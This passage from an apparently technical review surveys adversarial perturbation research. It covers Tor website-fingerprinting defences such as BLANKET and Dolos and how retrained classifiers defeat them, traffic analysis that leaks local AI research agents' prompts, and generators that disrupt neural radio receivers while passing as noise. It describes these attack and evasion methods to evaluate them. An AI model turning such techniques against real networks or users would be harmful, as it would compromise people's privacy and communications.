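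Retraining also takes little time. Sirinam and Juarez trained Deep Fingerprinting in about an hour on one graphics processor, compared with five hours for a BLANKET generator. An eavesdropper who has recordings of ordinary visits can apply the perturbations in software, the method used in both retests, without visiting the sites again.

### Dolos: adding a secret

One possible answer to retraining is to make the perturbations depend on something the eavesdropper doesn't have. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, used this idea in a system called Dolos, built at about the same time as BLANKET. Like BLANKET, Dolos computes its dummy packets before the connection starts, but it first uses a secret, derived partly from the user's private key, to choose a decoy site from a pool of 400,000. It then computes dummies that make the real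 site's traffic resemble the decoy's. An eavesdropper who runs Dolos with another secret will almost certainly get a different decoy and train on the wrong patterns.

With 30% extra bandwidth, Dolos caused classifiers trained on Dolos traffic generated with other secrets to misclassify at least 94.4% of visits. Shan and colleagues also retested Nasr and colleagues' method and found that retraining the classifier cut the method's protection from 92% to 16%. This implies that the retrained classifier was 84% accurate, close to what Mathews and colleagues later found. Elsewhere in their paper, Shan and colleagues give the protection after retraining as 76%. That figure matches the 24% classifier accuracy in Nasr and colleagues' own experiments and may come from them.

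Dolos needs separate dummies for each site, so choosing them requires knowing which site the user is visiting, though not the packets themselves. Its designers also considered only eavesdroppers who use packet directions, so their results don't show whether it would withstand an attack like Robust Fingerprinting, which also uses timing.

### Deployment in Tor

BLANKET would be hard to offer to all Tor users. Mathews and colleagues point out that most people don't use bridges, which are in limited supply. Tor's built-in framework for adding dummy packets can run by default and protect users from a malicious guard, but as of their 2023 study it could not delay real packets, and they judged it incompatible with the blind perturbations.

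Tor's developers had considered deploying a defence called WTF-PAD, but according to Shan and colleagues, they stopped implementing it after Deep Fingerprinting broke it.

### Fingerprinting attacks in 2025

Laboratory accuracies near 98% overstate the threat to ordinary Tor users. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 attacks under more realistic conditions. Robust Fingerprinting was the most accurate against a mixture of the WTF-PAD, Front and Walkie-Talkie defenses, at 95.8%. The mixture did not include the blind perturbations.

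Other conditions weakened the attacks much more than these defences did. When Deng and colleagues trained the networks on traffic from March 2024 and tested them on visits over the following 16 months, Robust Fingerprinting's accuracy fell to 69.1% and Deep Fingerprinting's to 52.5%, because websites and network conditions had changed. Robust Fingerprinting failed almost completely when users had several tabs open, although a system designed for that situation did considerably better. In tests that included sites outside the eavesdropper's list, only about half of the best attack's alerts were correct.

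An eavesdropper can recover some of the lost accuracy by retraining. With just ten new recordings per site, Robust Fingerprinting was 81.3% accurate on traffic from nine months after the original training and 70.0% accurate after 16 months.

Houmansadr later co-authored *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025), a traffic-analysis study of AI agents that research questions on the web. People run these agents on their own computers, often for privacy. The agents visit 70 to 140 domains, far more than a person browsing sporadically. An internet provider could recover over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in a user's prompts from just the addresses and timings of the visits. The attack remained effective when the eavesdropper saw only part of the traffic or the traffic contained noise. It does not involve Tor.

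## Neural-network radio receivers: perturbations sent over the air

### Three learned receivers

Bahramali and colleagues took their three target networks from earlier papers by other researchers, and each does a different job.

The first is an autoencoder link, in which two neural networks, trained together, replace the transmitter and the receiver. The transmitter's network turns one of 16 possible messages (4 bits) into seven complex symbols. Each symbol is a pair of numbers that describes the wave, so the receiver's network gets 14 numbers, distorted by noise, and must identify the message from them. Failure is measured by the block-error rate, the share of messages decoded wrongly.

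The second network takes 128 complex samples of a signal and classifies its modulation as one of 11 types. Spectrum monitors use such classifiers to find interference, and armed forces can use them to identify an enemy's transmissions. The dataset has 220,000 examples, and the attack tests used those in which the signal was ten times as powerful as the noise. The network's accuracy without perturbation was 0.69.

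The third is a receiver for OFDM, which spreads data over many narrow frequencies called subcarriers. The channel changes each subcarrier differently, so a receiver must estimate those changes before it can read the data. The transmitter helps by sending pilots, symbols the receiver already knows. The network in this test takes one block of pilots and one block of data across 64 subcarriers and outputs the data bits directly. The measure of failure is the bit error rate.

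### What the radio version adds to the generator

The perturber's main constraint is power. Bahramali and colleagues express it as the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which compares the two powers as they arrive at the receiver:

PSR = 10 · log₁₀(perturbation power / signal power)

The perturbation has about a quarter of the signal's power at a PSR of −6 dB, a tenth at −10 dB, and a hundredth at −20 dB.

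The generator's objective is the same as for DeepCorr, but the remapping function now enforces a power cap p. If the generator's output exceeds the cap, the function shrinks it:

G(z) becomes √p · G(z) / ‖G(z)‖

For example, the output (3, 4) has a power of 3² + 4² = 25. With a cap of 1, it becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a power of 1.

During training, a discriminator also pushes the perturbations to resemble Gaussian noise, the kind engineers usually assume in a radio channel. Another term in the training objective rewards distance between successive perturbations, so that the generator doesn't keep producing nearly identical ones.

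The last addition deals with timing. The perturber's wave and the transmitter's wave do not arrive in step, and keeping them in step would take close coordination with the transmitter. Bahramali and colleagues model the mismatch as a rotation by a random angle θ, applied to each complex symbol (a, b) of the perturbation:

(a, b) becomes (a cos θ − b sin θ, b cos θ + a sin θ)

A rotation of 90 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). The generator trains with random rotations, so it has to find perturbations that work at any angle.

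### Results without a defence

The main comparison is with single universal perturbations. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, showed that a well-designed perturbation could raise an autoencoder link's block-error rate by orders of magnitude and did more damage than jamming. They found that classical coding schemes withstood both kinds of attack better than autoencoders. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) likewise reports that autoencoder links degrade more under attack than a conventional link with a Hamming code, a simple error-correcting code. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from the learned design.

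Bahramali and colleagues converted Sadeghi and Larsson's code and compared it with their generator. The generator did more damage to the autoencoder link at each PSR they tested. Against receivers with no defence, it had no significant advantage over a single vector on modulation recognition and only a slight one on OFDM.

Training a perturbation generator took 53 seconds for the autoencoder link, 5 for modulation recognition and 46 for OFDM, about as long as computing a single perturbation vector or less. The perturbations did slightly less damage in the black-box setting than in the white-box setting.

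Bahramali and colleagues do not compare their generator with plain Gaussian noise of the same power, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from training the generator. The same is true of the largest drops for DeepCorr.

### Estimating and subtracting the perturbation

A receiver can use pilots, which are signals it has in advance, to estimate a perturbation that never changes. It subtracts the known pilot from the received signal, which leaves the perturbation plus random noise. Averaging the results over 10,000 pilots, the number used in these tests, shrinks the noise by a factor of 100 and leaves the perturbation unchanged. The receiver then subtracts this estimate from each incoming signal.

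The defence removed almost all of the effect of a single perturbation vector. In modulation recognition, accuracy was 0.67 under that attack and 0.69 with no attack. When the attack used the generator instead, accuracy fell to 0.23 despite the defence.

The method depends on the perturbation arriving at the same angle each time. If the angle were random for every pilot, even a fixed vector would average to zero, and the receiver would get no information from the average. Bahramali and colleagues don't explain how they handled the rotation in this test.

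Against the generator, the outcome depends on what the receiver's operator knows:

| Operator | Knowledge | Effect of subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Pilots only | Weakens the attack, unless the generator trained with the distance term |
| Structure-aware | The generator's design and training data | Makes the errors worse |
| Model-aware | The design and the trained weights | Cancels the attack |

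Using a generator does not guarantee varied perturbations. Without the distance term, the generator's perturbations were similar enough that the ad hoc operator could use their average to cancel much of the attack, but adding the distance term prevented this.

The structure-aware operator trains a copy of the generator, which ends up with different weights, and subtracts the copy's output from the received signal. If the two perturbations are unrelated, the subtraction leaves the attacker's perturbation in place and adds a second of similar power. The second may itself be harmful, because subtracting a perturbation is the same as adding it rotated by 180 degrees, and the generator learned to make perturbations that work at any angle.

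The 0.23 comes from this operator, so it includes damage that the defence caused. An operator who noticed the damage would stop subtracting. The comparison between 0.23 and 0.67 shows that subtraction fails against a generator, but it exaggerates how much stronger the generator is.

Bahramali and colleagues consider the model-aware operator unrealistic, because the operator can't learn the generator's weights from pilot signals. Keeping the weights secret is more plausible here than for Tor, where the defence has to be public software. But they don't explain why knowing the weights would be enough. The operator would also seem to need the random number used to generate each perturbation, unless perturbations from the same generator remain similar.

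### Adversarial training

The operator can also retrain the receiver on perturbed signals. At a PSR of −6 dB, the generator still raised the retrained autoencoder link's block-error rate by a factor of about 10,000. On OFDM, at −10 dB, it raised the bit error rate ninefold. A single perturbation vector had almost no effect in either case.

The single vector was easier for the receiver to defend against, because the receiver was trained on an estimate of the same vector the perturber kept using. A perturber could instead compute a new vector against the retrained receiver, an approach that worked well for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues against an image network. The radio tests do not include such a perturber, so they favour the generator over a fixed vector but not necessarily over one that is occasionally recomputed.

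### How well the perturbation passes for noise

To measure detectability, Bahramali and colleagues trained a small network to tell perturbations from Gaussian noise. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of perturbations it catches. A score of 1 is perfect, and they treat 0.5 as random guessing. The weight α sets how strongly the generator tries to imitate noise. These results are for the autoencoder link at −6 dB:

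| α | Detector's F1 score | Damage to the link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | Greatest |
| 50 | 0.61 | Slightly less |
| 500 | 0.53 | Much less, but still significant |

According to the paper's summary of this experiment, the attack can be made highly undetectable with a small loss of effectiveness. That description fits the middle row better than the last one, where the detector's accuracy is close to chance but the attack is much weaker.

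The test also covers only the statistical shape of the perturbation. The detector's noise samples had the same average and spread as the perturbations, so it could not use power to tell them apart, as a real receiver could. At the lowest noise levels in the autoencoder tests, a perturbation at −6 dB is several times as strong as the channel's own noise. An operator who monitors the noise level might notice the increase even if the perturbation's shape looks natural.

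### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes by adding random noise. The operator trains the network on noisy samples. For each new signal it then makes k noisy copies, classifies them all and takes a vote. If the vote is too close for 95% confidence, the classifier gives no answer. Bahramali and colleagues tested this on modulation recognition under attack, where σ is the strength of the added noise:

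| k | σ | Accuracy | Share of samples answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 25.76% | 25.76% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 16.04% | 53.15% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 87.97% | 29.84% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 81.91% | 47.12% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 87.68% | 32.39% |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 89.99% | 49.76% |

The high accuracies cover only the samples that the classifier answered. In the last row, it answered about half and got 90% of those right, so it correctly identified about 45% of all samples. The identical figures in the first row suggest a copying error.

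Bahramali and colleagues conclude that the defence is impractical, especially for a communication link, which can't discard half its messages. But doubling the number of copies, k, raised the share of samples answered at every noise level. They did not try more than 20 copies, and using more might have increased the share further.

### Tests with real transmitters

Bahramali and colleagues ran these experiments in simulation, where software adds the perturbation to the receiver's input. In a room, a transmitted perturbation bounces off walls and reaches the receiver along several paths, which strengthens some frequencies, weakens others and shifts the phase of each by a different amount. A single random rotation does not reproduce these differences between frequencies.

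Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, measured the consequences with a software-defined radio, a transmitter whose signal a computer can program freely. Their main target was FIRE, a neural network that helps a base station aim its antennas by predicting the channel to a client's device. They transmitted three kinds of interference under the same size limit and calculated how far each cut the achievable data rate:

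| Interference | Loss of data rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 13.1% |
| Ordinary universal perturbation | 14.5% |
| Perturbation designed for the perturber's channel | 26.9% |

The ordinary perturbation did barely more damage than noise, which casts doubt on attacks that have worked only in simulation. The third kind, which Liu and colleagues call RAFA, did about twice as much damage while using less than 5% of the client's power. To design it, the perturber uses the base station's transmissions to estimate the channel between itself and the base station, which is the same in both directions. Without knowledge of this channel, RAFA's effect on the signal-to-noise ratio of FIRE's predictions fell by 59.5%.

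Liu and colleagues call the 2021 attack infeasible in practice because it does not account for the perturber's channel or the lack of time synchronisation. But they did not transmit perturbations from the 2021 generator, and the ordinary perturbation they tested lacked even the 2021 attack's random rotation.

They also found adversarial training more useful than Bahramali and colleagues had. RAFA lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of FIRE's predictions from 17.8 to 10.2 dB. Adversarial training recovered about half of that loss, raising the ratio under attack to 14.1 dB, but it increased training time from about 5 minutes to 125.

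Chang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Magmaw*, came closer to testing the 2021 method. They attacked neural-network links that carry images, video, speech and text, again with software-defined radios. One baseline was a perturbation trained as in the 2021 paper, on a link that sends only simple numbered messages. At PSRs from −20 to −10 dB, it did about as much damage as random noise. The result shows that such perturbations do not transfer to very different links, but there appears to be no published test of whether they work over the air on the receivers they were designed for.

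Magmaw keeps much of the 2021 design, including a generator, a power cap, a discriminator and a term that rewards variety. It also trains against many kinds of link at once, with random time shifts and recorded channels, which was enough to make it work over the air. It lowered the quality of received images by up to 8 dB, or about six times the squared error.

Two of the 2021 findings about defences also held in these tests. When an operator who knew the generator's structure tried to subtract the perturbation, reception got worse, and adversarial training did not protect the links. Chang and colleagues attribute the second result to the huge number of possible perturbations and to the two generators' different weights. Retraining had worked well against the Tor perturbations, but in those tests the classifier trained on output from the same generator or one trained similarly.

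Many newer attacks have been tested only in simulation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Disruption*, compare 17 earlier studies and say only four model the channel from the perturber to the receiver. Their own generator takes that channel as an input, so it can adapt as the receiver moves, but they tested it only in simulation. Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate perturbations by selection and recombination, and report that autoencoder links are still vulnerable.

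Whoever perturbs a radio signal need not be an attacker either. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) uses perturbations to hide a signal's modulation from an eavesdropper's classifier. It leaves channel fading and tests against unknown classifiers to future work.

### Receivers with error correction

The OFDM system in the 2021 tests has no error-correcting code, unlike a 5G receiver. With such a code, the transmitter adds redundant bits, and a decoder uses them to correct errors after the neural network processes the signal. A complete receiver might therefore correct some of the extra bit errors that Bahramali and colleagues measured.

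Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, simulated two neural 5G receivers with an unrolled LDPC decoder. Standard gradient attacks on the decoder's final output did little more damage than Gaussian noise, and taking a hundred gradient steps worked no better than taking one.

The receivers were less robust than this suggests. The decoder updates its confidence in every bit in each of ten rounds. When it is already very confident, a small change in the input barely alters its output, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 in each early round. By the fifth round, the perturber has almost no gradient to follow.

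Saini and colleagues avoided the problem by targeting the confidence scores that the neural network passes to the decoder. On one receiver, their perturbations made half of all blocks fail at a PSR of −10 dB. Gaussian noise had the same effect only at −1.5 dB, about seven times the power. The perturber had not seen the test channels when computing the perturbations. At −8 dB, 63% of blocks failed on that receiver and 29% on the other.

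These results support the 2021 claim that learned receivers have weaknesses that random noise does not exploit. They also suggest that a generator trained on the final output of a complete 5G receiver could fail for lack of a usable gradient. But Saini and colleagues assumed perfect synchronisation and added the perturbation directly at the antennas. They describe the result as a vulnerability of the receiver model rather than a practical over-the-air attack.
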